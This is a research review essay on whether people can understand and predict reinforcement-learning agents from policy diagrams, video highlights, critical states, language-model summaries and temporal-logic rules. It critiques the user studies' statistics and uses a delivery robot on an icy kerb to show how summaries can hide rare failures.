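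Professional experience can be just as limited. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate the probability of failure. If failures are independent, an engineer who has worked on ten dams has a 97% chance of never having seen such a failure. The manager of a single robot is in a similar position, while the company that made it may see collisions every week across its fleet.

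An accident can change people's behaviour, but often only for a time. Slovic and colleagues report that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. They also cite research finding that people living on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst that could happen. A manager might likewise watch the robot closely after a collision, and some of this caution would be justified if ice tends to persist. But the manager would relax as the memory faded, whether or not the ice had melted.

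None of these observations measures how well people can combine a stated risk over many steps. If the risk of collision is 0.2% per crossing, the probability of at least one collision is 18% over 100 crossings and about 86% over 1,000. Readers may be tempted to multiply the risk by the number of crossings, which gives a close estimate of 20% for 100 crossings but an impossible 200% for 1,000. Readers who take 0.2% as the overall risk will greatly underestimate it in both cases.

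The multiplication gives the expected number of collisions, which is two in 1,000 crossings. This number remains correct even when icy days come in spells, whereas the 86% probability of at least one collision can then change greatly. It does not show whether collisions will be spread out or come together in one bad winter, so an overseer may need both figures.

A diagram should also give the risk for the period that the overseer is deciding about, such as one crossing for an operator with a stop button or a whole winter for the manager who approves the robot. Gross's chain gives a 3.55% probability of a bridge failure over 20 years, which would be about 0.18% a year if the risk were the same every year. A reader who has only the annual figure must compound it to find the 20-year risk, a calculation that a computer can do exactly.

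The wording of a question can also change people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and Don MacGregor in which four groups judged how deadly 13 conditions were. One group estimated deaths per 100,000 people affected. Another learned how many people had the condition and estimated how many of them died. A third estimated how many people survived for each one who died. The fourth learned how many people had died and estimated how many others had the condition but survived. The researchers converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000.

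| Condition | Deaths per 100,000 | Number who died | Survivors for each death | Number who survived | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |
| Stroke | 11,011 | 4,648 | 181 | 24,758 | 11,765 |
| Heart attack | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |

For strokes, asking directly for a rate produced a nearly correct answer, while asking about survivors for each death produced an answer 65 times too low. For influenza, the direct question produced an answer almost 400 times too high. No wording was best throughout. The participants were estimating risks from memory, so the results do not show which format is easiest to read. But they suggest that tests of an overseer's understanding can give very different results depending on whether the overseer is asked for collisions per 1,000 crossings or for safe crossings between collisions.

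### Transitions learned from a sequence

Someone who watches the robot for long enough may learn its habits without seeing a diagram or any numbers. *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory* (2018) examines how people who see a sequence of events learn which ones tend to follow others. It proposes that learners sometimes misremember the order of events, and so link an event to those two or more steps earlier as well as to the one immediately before. This blurs their estimates of the true probabilities, but it can be useful because it connects events that belong to the same group even if one never directly follows the other.

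In a simplified version of this process applied to the kerb example, an onlooker watches repeated visits and, one time in five, links an event to the state two steps back instead of the one just before it. The onlooker would learn a collision risk of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from the icy kerb, slightly below the true 0.2. The onlooker would also learn a direct link from the approach to a collision, with a strength of 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004, although the robot can never go straight from one to the other.

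Readers of a diagram can check the order of events, so they should make this kind of error less often than people who learn by watching. They might still make it when relying on memory, but remembering a drawing is a different task from learning from a sequence. The blurring in this example reduces the apparent risk on ice by a fifth, while the merged kerb box reduces it a hundredfold. The bigger problem for the onlooker is getting enough experience, since the robot averages only one collision in 500 visits.

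## Experiments in which people read policy diagrams

Studies of fault trees and gambles show how people treat omissions and small risks in general. Other studies have given people a policy diagram, or something close to one, and tested what they learned about the agent. Participants did well when the diagram contained the answer and they could tell where to look for it. These studies provide much less evidence about what people expect from an agent when they can no longer see the diagram, and almost none about rare behaviour.

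### Matching a replay to an agent

Takagi and colleagues compared two ways of presenting runs of a game. Nine participants watched an animation and had to pick the matching run from six, each played by an agent trained with a different algorithm. In half of the questions, the six runs were also full animations. In the other half, they were abstracted into a map, in which arrows joined pictures of typical moments, and a slider, which showed the same pictures in chronological order. Each participant answered ten questions, two for each of five games, with no time limit.

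Accuracy did not differ significantly between the full and the abstracted runs in any of the games. Takagi and colleagues call the two "comparable" and take this as a sign that their method keeps the important information about an agent's behaviour, but nine people are too few to support that. If all nine had been right about a game with the full animations and only five with the abstracted runs, accuracy would have fallen from 100% to 56%. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, would still have given p = 0.08, above their threshold of 0.05. Even with all nine right on the full animations, at least five would have had to be wrong with the abstracted runs for the difference to be significant.

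To show that two displays are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough answers to rule out a difference that large. If the true accuracy were 80% with both displays, nine answers for each would give the estimated difference a margin of error of about 37 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 120 answers for each display. Takagi and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and designed the study to run online so that larger and more varied groups could take part later.

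The participants' comments are more informative than their scores. Participants used the slider, which is more like a film strip, more often than the map, which resembles a policy diagram. One who saw no purpose in the map "skimmed through the nodes to compare to the original animation". People who solved the task with the slider were comparing pictures, which requires no prediction.

### Finding the box and naming the action

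The experiment by McCalmon and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can predict what an agent will do. They used Mountain Car, the exercise with the underpowered car, and recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw one frame of the car and a diagram of the agent's policy, then said which box matched the frame and which action the agent would probably take next.

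One group saw a diagram made with McCalmon and colleagues' own method, another saw one made with Topin and Veloso's, and a third saw one made with a method that Tom Zahavy and colleagues published in 2016, which puts pictures in the boxes. A fourth group had no diagram and answered only the question about the action. All the workers had good records on the site. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and had to spend at least 60 seconds on the first question and at least 30 on the second.

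According to the abstract, people interpreted the agent correctly 80% of the time with the new diagram and 10% of the time with the next best. Those figures include only the 20 slowest responses for each diagram. The table gives the results for all responses, then the share of workers who answered both questions correctly among the slowest 20 and among the rest.

| Diagram | Responses | Right box | Right action | Both right | Both right, slowest 20 | Both right, the rest |
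|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | – | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 10% | 20% |
| McCalmon and colleagues | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 80% | 62% |

Over all responses, the new diagram scored 70% and its closest rival 16%. Excluding people who rush is reasonable, but the timer already prevented the worst of that. Selecting responses by speed can also distort a comparison, because the diagram itself affects how long people take. Here the selection raised the new diagram's score and lowered its rival's, increasing the advantage from about four to one to eight to one.

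The advantage remains without the selection. With samples of this size, the margins of error are about 55% to 81% for the 70% figure and about 8% to 29% for the 16% figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The original paper reports 120 workers, while the longer account by Liu and colleagues reports 163, which matches the number of responses. If the lower figure is right, some workers answered more than once and the margins should be slightly wider.

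Before the second question, which was about the agent's action, workers who had chosen the wrong box were told the right one, so they could look up the action on the arrows leaving it. With the new diagram, 32 of the 36 workers who had chosen the right box named the right action, as did 8 of the 10 who had been corrected. The workers who named the right action could read the diagram, but their answers don't show that they had formed an understanding of the agent that they could use without it.

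Takagi, McCalmon, Liu and their colleagues all let participants keep the diagram while answering questions. Kieras and Bovair tested their learners again a week after training to measure what they remembered. A depot manager who studies the robot's diagram in October and has to make a decision in January also relies on memory.

### Worse than guessing

Of the 33 workers without a diagram, 1 chose the right action. The car has three actions (accelerate left, accelerate right, or neither), so random guesses would be right about a third of the time. A group of 33 guessers would get at most one right answer about once in 37,000 attempts.

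These workers evidently relied on a reasonable but wrong idea. As McCalmon and colleagues point out, someone who sees the car and the flag on the right-hand hill may suppose that the car should simply accelerate right, but its engine is too weak for that. The researchers picked this exercise because the agent's behaviour is counter-intuitive, and they picked the three frames by hand. The 3% therefore shows how badly common sense can fail on well-chosen cases, but it does not measure how well people predict agents in general without a diagram.

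It also makes a poor baseline for the other diagrams. McCalmon and colleagues conclude that every diagram helped people understand the agent, since even the weakest raised accuracy from 3% to 28%. But 28% is slightly below chance, so a diagram that only confused people into dropping their first idea and guessing at random would have raised accuracy about as much.

Confident mistakes like these are the best reason to give an overseer a diagram. A manager who has never seen the robot in winter may assume that it waits for ice to clear, because a sensible person would. The manager would learn otherwise from a diagram with a box for the icy kerb and an arrow marked "cross", much as the workers did from the Mountain Car diagram, but not from one that merges icy and clear kerbs into a single box.

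### Labels or grouping

McCalmon and colleagues' diagram grouped the states by a different method than the other two diagrams did. It was also the only one that described each group in plain language, for example as "high up on the left slope". The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the grouping method from that of the descriptions.

The answers suggest that the labels accounted for much of readers' success in finding the right box. Only 1 worker in 39 found it in Topin and Veloso's diagram, which had neither descriptions nor pictures, whereas 42% found it in Zahavy and colleagues' diagram, which had pictures. Labels that describe a car's position and speed make it fairly easy to match a box to a frame. Even after learning which box was right, most readers of the two rival diagrams still named the wrong action. In Zahavy and colleagues' diagram, those who had found the box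 themselves did no better on the action (7 of 19) than those who had needed the correction (14 of 26). If people cannot read the action from a box they have been shown, the diagram probably presents its information poorly.

A fairer comparison would use the same kind of plain-language labels on all three diagrams. Topin and Veloso's program already lists the features that define each box, so an engineer could turn those lists into short descriptions. Any remaining difference in accuracy would then come from how states are grouped into boxes. Without that test, the experiment is good evidence for writing labels that lay readers understand, but it only weakly supports any particular way of forming the boxes.

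The distinction between labels and groupings matters for safety because readers can tell when they don't understand a label, but not when a clearly labelled box mixes dry and icy kerbs. Readers of such a box would probably still do well on both of McCalmon and colleagues' questions.

McCalmon and colleagues also tested diagrams of different sizes on readers. They report that the size their program chose best balanced how well people understood the diagram with how consistent the agent's actions were within each box. This supports the program's choice for the Mountain Car agent, but the comparison did not include hazards that a smaller diagram would hide.

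*ATA*, whose method trains the agent to fit its diagram, also tested its diagrams on people. Its abstract reports that users' predictions became 35.7% more accurate on average. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. If users of the older diagrams were right half the time, it could mean a rise to 68% or, if the figure is in percentage points, to 86%.

Some of the gain may come from the agent rather than from how the diagram explains it. Training on grouped states can produce an agent with simpler behavior, which would be easier to predict from any diagram. Each box also has only one action, and the Mountain Car results suggest that people read a box's action well when the labels are clear.

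### Figures that readers can look up

A diagram can also show the long-run figures that people find hard to work out from single arrows. The boxes in Liu and colleagues' diagrams give the expected number of steps to the goal as well as the failure probability. In a second experiment, about 50 students from different disciplines at Wake Forest University read these diagrams for Mountain Car and a simple grid world. About three-quarters of them said they knew nothing about reinforcement learning or had only heard of it. The students answered three questions with the diagram on the screen.

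| Question | Correct, grid world | Correct, Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps will the agent take to finish? | 60.8% | 79.5% |
| How likely is it to fail from the start? | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| What will it do in a given box? | 96.1% | 97.7% |

The scores for failure are encouraging because they show that nearly everyone can find and report a probability that a computer has already calculated. However, there was no comparison group, and copying a number is much easier than estimating it. Reading the number correctly also doesn't help when it is a misleading average, as in the merged kerb box.

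The question about steps produced the most errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that in the grid world, many students counted squares in the picture of the grid instead of using the diagram. Students who began with little confidence in their understanding of the task did better on this question. In the grid world, 10 of 11 answers were correct among those who started at 0 or 1 on a confidence scale from 0 to 3, compared with 21 of 40 among those who started at 2 or 3. In Mountain Car, the figures were 13 of 14 and 22 of 30.

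The researchers suggest that confident people do not rely on the diagram because they think they already know how the task works. The groups with low confidence were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the explanation is right, the managers with the most experience of a robot may be the least likely to consult its diagram when conditions change, which would be a problem for oversight.

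The students could then invent up to three "what if" situations, see the matching part of the diagram, and judge whether the agent's behaviour was the best available. According to the abstract, 68.2% of users became more confident in their understanding after asking such questions. In the tables, however, confidence rose for only 29.4% of users in the grid world and 47.7% in Mountain Car, and fell for almost a fifth in each. The grid-world figure is lower than the abstract's partly because 31 of the 51 students had started at the top of the scale. Greater confidence would be an improvement only among users who understood the agent.

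### Charts and clips of the same behaviour

Diagrams of policies for several agents are far larger than those for one. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) studied teams of robots that rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire. With only three robots, the diagram of the team's policy had 63 states and 577 transitions. They considered diagrams of this size too complex for people, so they kept only the most probable path from the start to the completed mission. They drew it as a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage at which the team finishes a task.

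One experiment had 116 participants, recruited through university mailing lists. Each person answered two questions using a chart and two using an animated clip of the most probable path. One question asked which robots are required to remove an obstacle, with seven possible answers. Participants got an average of 1.8 out of 2 right with charts and 0.9 with clips.

The chart and the clip were based on the same path, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between the Mountain Car diagrams. It supports the view that a static summary can make the division of labour easier to see than a clip does. The statistical test overstates the certainty, because its reported degrees of freedom (462) fit a calculation that treats all 464 answers as independent, although each person gave four. Still, the gap between 90% and 45% is too wide to be explained by this error.

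Participants answered about half as many questions correctly with clips as with charts, but their own ratings would not have revealed this gap. They felt that clips helped them understand the robots about as well as charts did. They rated charts significantly higher for completeness, but not for any of the other six qualities, which included understanding and trust.

The chart shows only the most probable path. Because it has no branches, it avoids the main difficulty that the theory of mental models predicts for readers, but it also leaves out every alternative to that path. A reader could correctly answer every question about a chart of the delivery robot's most probable path without learning about the ice or the possible collision.

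The same participants also read short texts that answered questions such as when a flying robot rescues the victim. An older method listed irrelevant conditions about the fire and the obstacle, and did not explain that the flying robot needs a ground robot's help with the rescue. Boggess and colleagues' version used knowledge of the task to select the relevant robots and features. People answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly on average with this version, compared with 2.3 with the older method. This strongly supports trimming explanations, provided that whoever decides what is relevant gets it right. An engineer who did not think of ice as relevant to crossing a road would filter it out of the explanation.

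### Several plans instead of one

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the same three researchers studied robots that each follow their own policy. They compared a new summary with a set of policy diagrams, one per robot, displayed side by side. The new summary starts as a diagram showing which tasks must come before which in a single run. For each of the three most frequent plans in 100 runs, participants saw a table of which robot does what and a list of rules about task order instead of this diagram.

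Twenty people used both kinds of summary. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the tables and rules and 3.1 with the policy diagrams, a statistically significant difference. The questions asked whether certain robots can do a task, which robots are most likely to do it, and whether one task must always come before another. Readers of the side-by-side diagrams had to work out how the robots cooperate. The highlighted routes could also mislead them, because each robot's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely plan.

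When researchers tested policy diagrams against a plainer format, the plainer format did better. This result applies to teams, where the information about cooperation is spread across separate diagrams, and it may not hold for a single robot at a kerb. Participants rated the two formats about equally on everything except completeness. The researchers suggest that participants may have liked the diagrams' familiar flowchart layout even though it was less clear.

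The new summary is also much smaller, but partly because it covers much less. In a test with nine robots and seven tasks, the side-by-side diagrams had 534 boxes and covered all 100 runs, while the new diagram for a single run had 8 boxes. No two runs produced the same new diagram, so any three of the new diagrams would have represented 3% of the recorded behaviour.

Participants received bonuses for answers that were correct "based on the provided summarizations", so the test could not detect what the summaries left out. This matters for questions that contain the words "can" or "always". For example, if task A comes before task B in the three most frequent plans, a reader may conclude that it always does, even if the order is reversed in one run out of 100.

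A further experiment with 21 people compared two versions of an explanation. One listed only the tasks certain to follow a given task, while the other added tasks that "may" follow. After a statement such as "robot 2 checks the stairs", participants chose all the tasks that could come next. They did significantly better with the second version and took no longer to answer.

Part of this improvement was unavoidable, because people answering from the first version had no reason to select a task it did not mention. Readers also coped easily with the extra uncertainty, which is the useful finding. A line such as "the robot may collide" could be equally easy to read. But the program in this experiment adds "may" when the order of two tasks is unclear. It would need a different rule and a record of the event to mention a collision.

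### Usual behaviour in every test

The experiments cover three of the four tests of understanding, though some of them only in an easy form.

| Experiment | What people did | Closest test of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Takagi and colleagues | Matched an animation to one of six runs | Recognising an agent |
| McCalmon and colleagues | Matched a frame to a box and named the next action | Predicting the next action, with the diagram in view |
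| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Looked up steps, failure probability and an action | Predicting the next action and the long run, from displayed figures |
| *ATA* | Predicted the agent's behaviour | Predicting the next action |
| Boggess and colleagues | Said which robots do which tasks | Predicting a long run, along its most probable path |
| *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* | Judged who can do a task, and in what order | Predicting a long run, from the most frequent plans |

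None of these experiments tested whether people could spot a fault in an agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues came nearest when they asked students whether the agent's behaviour was the best available, but they left faulty agents to future work. Other kinds of explanation have been tested this way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for instance, describes a randomised trial in which 70 people tried to identify the causes of an agent's failures. Researchers also continue to use matching tasks, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) does for written summaries. Some work on policy diagrams relies on measurements of the diagrams themselves, such as the metrics and case study in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024).

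Takagi, McCalmon, Liu, Boggess and their colleagues did not plant a rare failure for readers to find. The Mountain Car frames showed the car on the left slope, at the bottom and on the right slope, all places it passes in an ordinary run. Readers saw the robot teams' most probable or most frequent plans. *ATA*'s result is an average, so a rare failure would hardly have changed it even if the test had included one.

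Adding a picture of a rare situation to these tests would not be enough. Suppose McCalmon and colleagues' workers saw a photograph of the delivery robot at an icy kerb, together with the diagram that merges the two kerbs. They would correctly choose the box "at the kerb" and the action "cross", even though the diagram does not show the one-in-five chance of a collision there. The test would expose this problem only if the workers also had to say how likely the robot was to reach the other side safely.

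Topin and Veloso wanted people to be able to use their diagrams to follow an agent's common routes and predict future ones. They also had a more demanding use in mind, which was verifying that the agent's behaviour stays the same when certain features change. For the delivery robot, this would mean checking whether ice changes what it does. The experiments with policy diagrams described here did not test whether readers could do this.

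## Experiments with clips, text and rules, and on spotting faults

Policy diagrams are meant to cover everything an agent usually does, which limits the space for rare situations. Other summaries show only a few clips, chosen because a wrong action at those moments would have serious consequences. Researchers have tested such clips, as well as written summaries and formal rules, on tasks closer to an overseer's job. Participants chose between agents, decided when to take control, predicted actions in new situations, and judged whether an agent would stay safe.

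### Choosing moments by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a program that makes short video clips of an agent. The program runs the agent in simulation and gives every state s an importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

Q(s, a) is again the expected total reward, so the importance is the gap between the agent's best and worst options. A driver's choice between two streets that lead home equally fast has almost no importance, but the choice of whether to take a motorway exit has a lot, because missing the exit causes a long delay. The program selects the five most important moments from 50 simulated runs, provided they are far enough apart, and shows each in a 40-step clip. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already chosen to avoid filling the summary with near-identical clips.

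Topin and Veloso's formula gives a feature less importance the rarer it is, but this one ignores frequency. Suppose the delivery robot's value estimates are correct and waiting means waiting until the ice clears. At the icy kerb, waiting loses no points and crossing loses 8 on average, so the importance is the difference between them, 8. At the dry kerb it is zero. A single icy visit would therefore rank above any number of dry ones. However, it can only be ranked if the simulation includes it, and if 1% of visits are icy, the probability that 50 visits include no ice is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

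Amir and Amir tested the clips with three versions of an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty online participants watched clips of two versions at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better player were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips.

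The opening clips were especially misleading for the easiest pair, the weakest and strongest players. Participants often called the strongest player risky, so Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early on. An overseer who judges a robot by its first few minutes at work could misjudge it in the same way.

In the second experiment, the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest player included a clip of the ghosts catching it, and participants often mentioned this when they rejected that player. People can evidently use a failure they see to judge a player. But participants only had to pick the better of two players, and an overseer who prefers one robot to another may still not know whether either is safe.

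In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues asked whether such clips work better with an explanation of each decision. Their 133 participants saw three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals. Some saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and others saw randomly sampled ones. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's network.

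The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered to an agent's strategy, and more satisfied. Without maps, they were also better at picking the stronger agent. The maps made no significant difference, although there were signs they helped people describe strategies in words when the clips were well chosen. One participant did not know whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. For the delivery robot, a map could show that the network ignores the ice, but only if someone first selects an image with ice in it.

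### Critical states and the decision to take control

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot at all and when to take over from it. They call a state critical if the choice of action there matters greatly, and give two ways to find such states. One selects states in which the agent is decisive,

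H(π(·|s)) < t,

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action and t is a threshold. McCalmon and colleagues mark boxes in red on the same principle. The other uses values:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t, both taken over all actions a.

The entropy rule fails for an agent that always picks the same action in a given state, because its entropy is zero in every state and so every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents to act as randomly as possible without losing much reward, so that the agents would strongly favor one action only where the choice affects reward. Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found the value rule more reliable.

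Using the average instead of the minimum matters when there are many actions. Suppose a robot has ten actions, nine harmless and one that loses 8 points. Amir and Amir's importance is 8, although a competent robot would never consider the bad action, a problem Amir and Amir acknowledge. Huang and colleagues' measure is only 0.8, but it rises to 7.2 if nine actions lose 8 points and only one is safe.

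Critical states are meant to reveal three kinds of fault. The agent may take the wrong action in a state it considers critical, treat a harmless state as critical, or fail to list a state that a person knows to be critical. Huang and colleagues argue that in the last case the person should refuse to use the agent or be ready to take control in that state. For example, a manager who knows that ice is dangerous would notice that none of the robot's critical states involves ice and conclude that the robot does not understand the danger.

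They tested this reasoning with 72 online participants and the video game Pong. Participants saw a set of critical states that was either correct or had one planted fault, or they read only that the agent "wins in 95% of cases". Seeing a wrong action sharply reduced their trust, their willingness to use the agent and their belief that it could manage without help. A missing critical state did not significantly reduce any of the three. People who saw a set with a missing or unnecessary state took control somewhat more often at the dangerous moments, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

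Each group had only about 12 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the pattern matches the fault-tree experiments, in which people barely adjusted for missing branches. It also suggests that people respond far more to a clip of a robot crossing on ice than to the absence of any clip with ice.

People who had seen the agent take a wrong action also took control more often even in a state where the choice hardly mattered. Almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly still took control in similar dangerous states.

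In a second study, 60 people supervised two simulated cars. One car crashed once every 700 steps on average and the other once every 640, but the second also failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Each person saw either ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of driving for both cars. Only those who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse car than from the better one. Their trust ratings also tended to be higher for the better car, but not significantly.

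The people who saw critical states were less likely to take control from either car than those who had seen random states or a minute of driving. Huang and colleagues count this as building trust. It is a benefit if people had been interfering unnecessarily, but critical states also made people more willing to let the worse car keep driving.

### Dangers the agent does not recognise

Both methods usually rely on the agent's own values, so they can miss a danger the agent never learned about, as Topin and Veloso's program can. If the careless robot trained only in summer, the icy kerb has the lowest possible importance. With correct values its importance would be 8, but a robot that had those values and always took the action it valued most would wait.

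Even a robot that expects to lose 8 points by crossing will cross if it wrongly expects waiting to be just as bad. The importance computed for the icy kerb is then also zero. So a careful robot's summary would include a clip of it waiting on ice, while a careless robot's summary might show no ice at all. A person who saw only the careless robot's summary would have to notice that ice was missing.

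Some faults would still appear. If training penalised delay so heavily that the robot assigns waiting a much lower value than crossing, the program will pick the icy kerb because of that gap, and the overseer will see the robot roll onto the ice. Clips selected by the agent's values are therefore better at revealing strong but wrong preferences than what the agent has failed to learn.

Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may not rank highly the states that people consider important. In their first experiment, participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips only for the strongest player. Amir and Amir give one possible reason, which is that the other two players had less accurate values. They suggest combining importance estimates from several agents. This would help if at least one agent had learned about ice, but if all the robots were trained in the same summer, none of them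 would have. Another possible remedy is a separate estimate of risk, like the one Shefin and colleagues add to their diagrams.

Participants' confidence did not reflect what the clips left out. When participants compared the two better players, HIGHLIGHTS clips made them significantly more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may find a short summary sufficient because they do not know what it omits.

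### What people expect in situations they have not seen

A short summary leaves out most of what an agent does, so readers have to infer the rest. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied two ways to do so. A reader can find the most similar situation in the summary and expect the same action, or work out the agent's goal and predict the action that best serves it. Computer models of the first method are a form of imitation learning, and models of the second are called inverse reinforcement learning.

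In computer simulations, a summary usually worked best when the program choosing its examples correctly assumed which method the simulated reader used. Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people on two tasks. In one, an agent chose drug treatments based on six blood measurements, and the researchers disguised the names so that medical knowledge would not help. In the other, an agent moved across a grid of coloured squares. After studying a summary, people predicted nine of the agent's actions in situations the summary did not include.

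| Task | Random guessing | Summary for readers who compare situations | Summary for readers who infer a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 25% | 45% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | 20% | 38% | 37% |

In the treatment task, 78% of participants described comparing situations, and only one described inferring a goal. Participants did significantly better with the summary designed for comparison. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described comparing situations, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Neither summary had a clear advantage there, but people who inferred a goal were right 66% of the time, while those who compared situations were right 27% of the time.

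The best summary depends on both the task and the reader. People may also rely on different features from those the program uses. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they were told in the instructions that it navigated only by colour.

Most readers of McCalmon and colleagues' diagram named the right action, but they could look it up in the diagram. Lage and colleagues' participants could also consult a summary while answering, but it did not contain the answers, and they averaged at most 45% with either summary. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but high scores at reading a summary clearly do not guarantee good predictions about situations it does not cover.

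Each method of prediction fails for a different kind of delivery robot. Someone who has seen a robot cross only on dry ground and compares situations will expect it to cross on ice too, which is wrong if the robot is careful. Someone who infers that its goal is to deliver parcels safely will expect it to wait, which is wrong if the robot is careless. Neither person can tell which kind of robot it is without seeing an example on ice.

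People may still have this problem when they train an agent themselves. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) had 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, teach a simulated racing car. Half taught it by driving it themselves. The others could also give instructions in words, which a language model used to design the agent's policy. They could read a description of the agent's strategy too. Everyone could test their car on the training track as often as they liked.

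On that track, the two kinds of car had similar average speeds, about 50 and 51 on the study's scale. On tracks they had never seen, the cars taught with instructions were about 8 points faster, but their teachers did not rate them significantly higher for unfamiliar tracks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users could not identify what allowed these cars to cope with new situations. With 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in expectations. Each person also taught only one kind of car, so they could not compare the two.

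### Text that people prefer

Viewers of clips have to work out an agent's strategy for themselves, while a written summary can describe it directly. *From Actions to Words* presents SySLLM, a program that turns each observation and action into a sentence, then has a large language model summarise the agent's behaviour from these sentences. For an agent that unlocks doors in a small grid world, the summary described the agent as turning towards the nearest key or door.

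The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192. Participants watched an agent for two minutes, then read a SySLLM summary and watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of the same agent. They rated the summary higher than the clips on all eight measures, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% preferred it overall.

In a second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to match the summaries to videos of three agents. *From Actions to Words* says that readers of the text did "equally well or better", but none of the three differences was statistically significant. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier account of the study, gives odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither format was consistently ahead. The results don't show that the two are equal either. If about 96 people saw each format and 70% of them were right, the margin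 of error for the difference would be about 13 percentage points.

The study therefore shows that people prefer the text, but not that they learn more from it. For one agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the clips, but not significantly more accurate. An organisation that chose its summaries based on overseers' preferences would choose the text, and its overseers might become more confident without getting better at telling agents apart.

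Participants liked the text partly because it gave reasons. One wrote that the agent in the video seemed to turn at random corners and that "The summary explains why." But the language model had only a record of what the agent saw, what it did and the rewards it received. Neither this record nor a chain contains the agent's reasons. Any reason in the summary is therefore the language model's inference, and participants could find a plausible but wrong reason as satisfying as the right one.

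Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, checked the content of the SySLLM summaries. They watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the SySLLM summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counted as half. Every expert rejected the statement that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path".

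The experts' videos lasted about two minutes, so the experts could catch false statements about ordinary behaviour but would rarely notice that a summary had left out a rare event. The method also aims to describe recurring patterns. It used 50 recorded runs for most of its agents, and that many runs would probably include no ice, just like 50 simulated visits to the kerb. The language model could then truthfully write that the robot crossed safely every time. Someone must also have thought to include ice, as with diagrams built from written features.

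### Approving rules that permit failure

Formal rules avoid some of these problems because they specify what an agent must do in every case, including cases that have never occurred. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, which combines conditions with time limits. For example, G[0,20](d > 2) means that the distance d must stay above 2 from time 0 to time 20, while F[0,20](d > 2) means that d must exceed 2 at least once in that period.

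Researchers often describe such rules as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the papers' authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The task was based on a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never move. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them. Before the test, participants learned the notation and practised with feedback.

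Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the 60 rule sets were valid, so approving every one without reading it would score 50% on average.

People tended to judge the rules valid even when they weren't. They were right significantly more often than wrong when the rules were valid, but wrong significantly more often than right when the rules allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. Wrongly approving rules is the more dangerous mistake for an overseer, because it means accepting an agent whose rules permit failure.

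The theory of mental models may explain this. To approve a rule set correctly, a person has to consider every plan that obeys it, but a single losing plan is enough to reject it. People who imagine one sensible plan and see it win may stop there. If a rule requires the delivery robot to reach the far side within five minutes, a person can easily picture a safe crossing on a dry day and overlook that the rule also permits, and may even require, crossing on ice.

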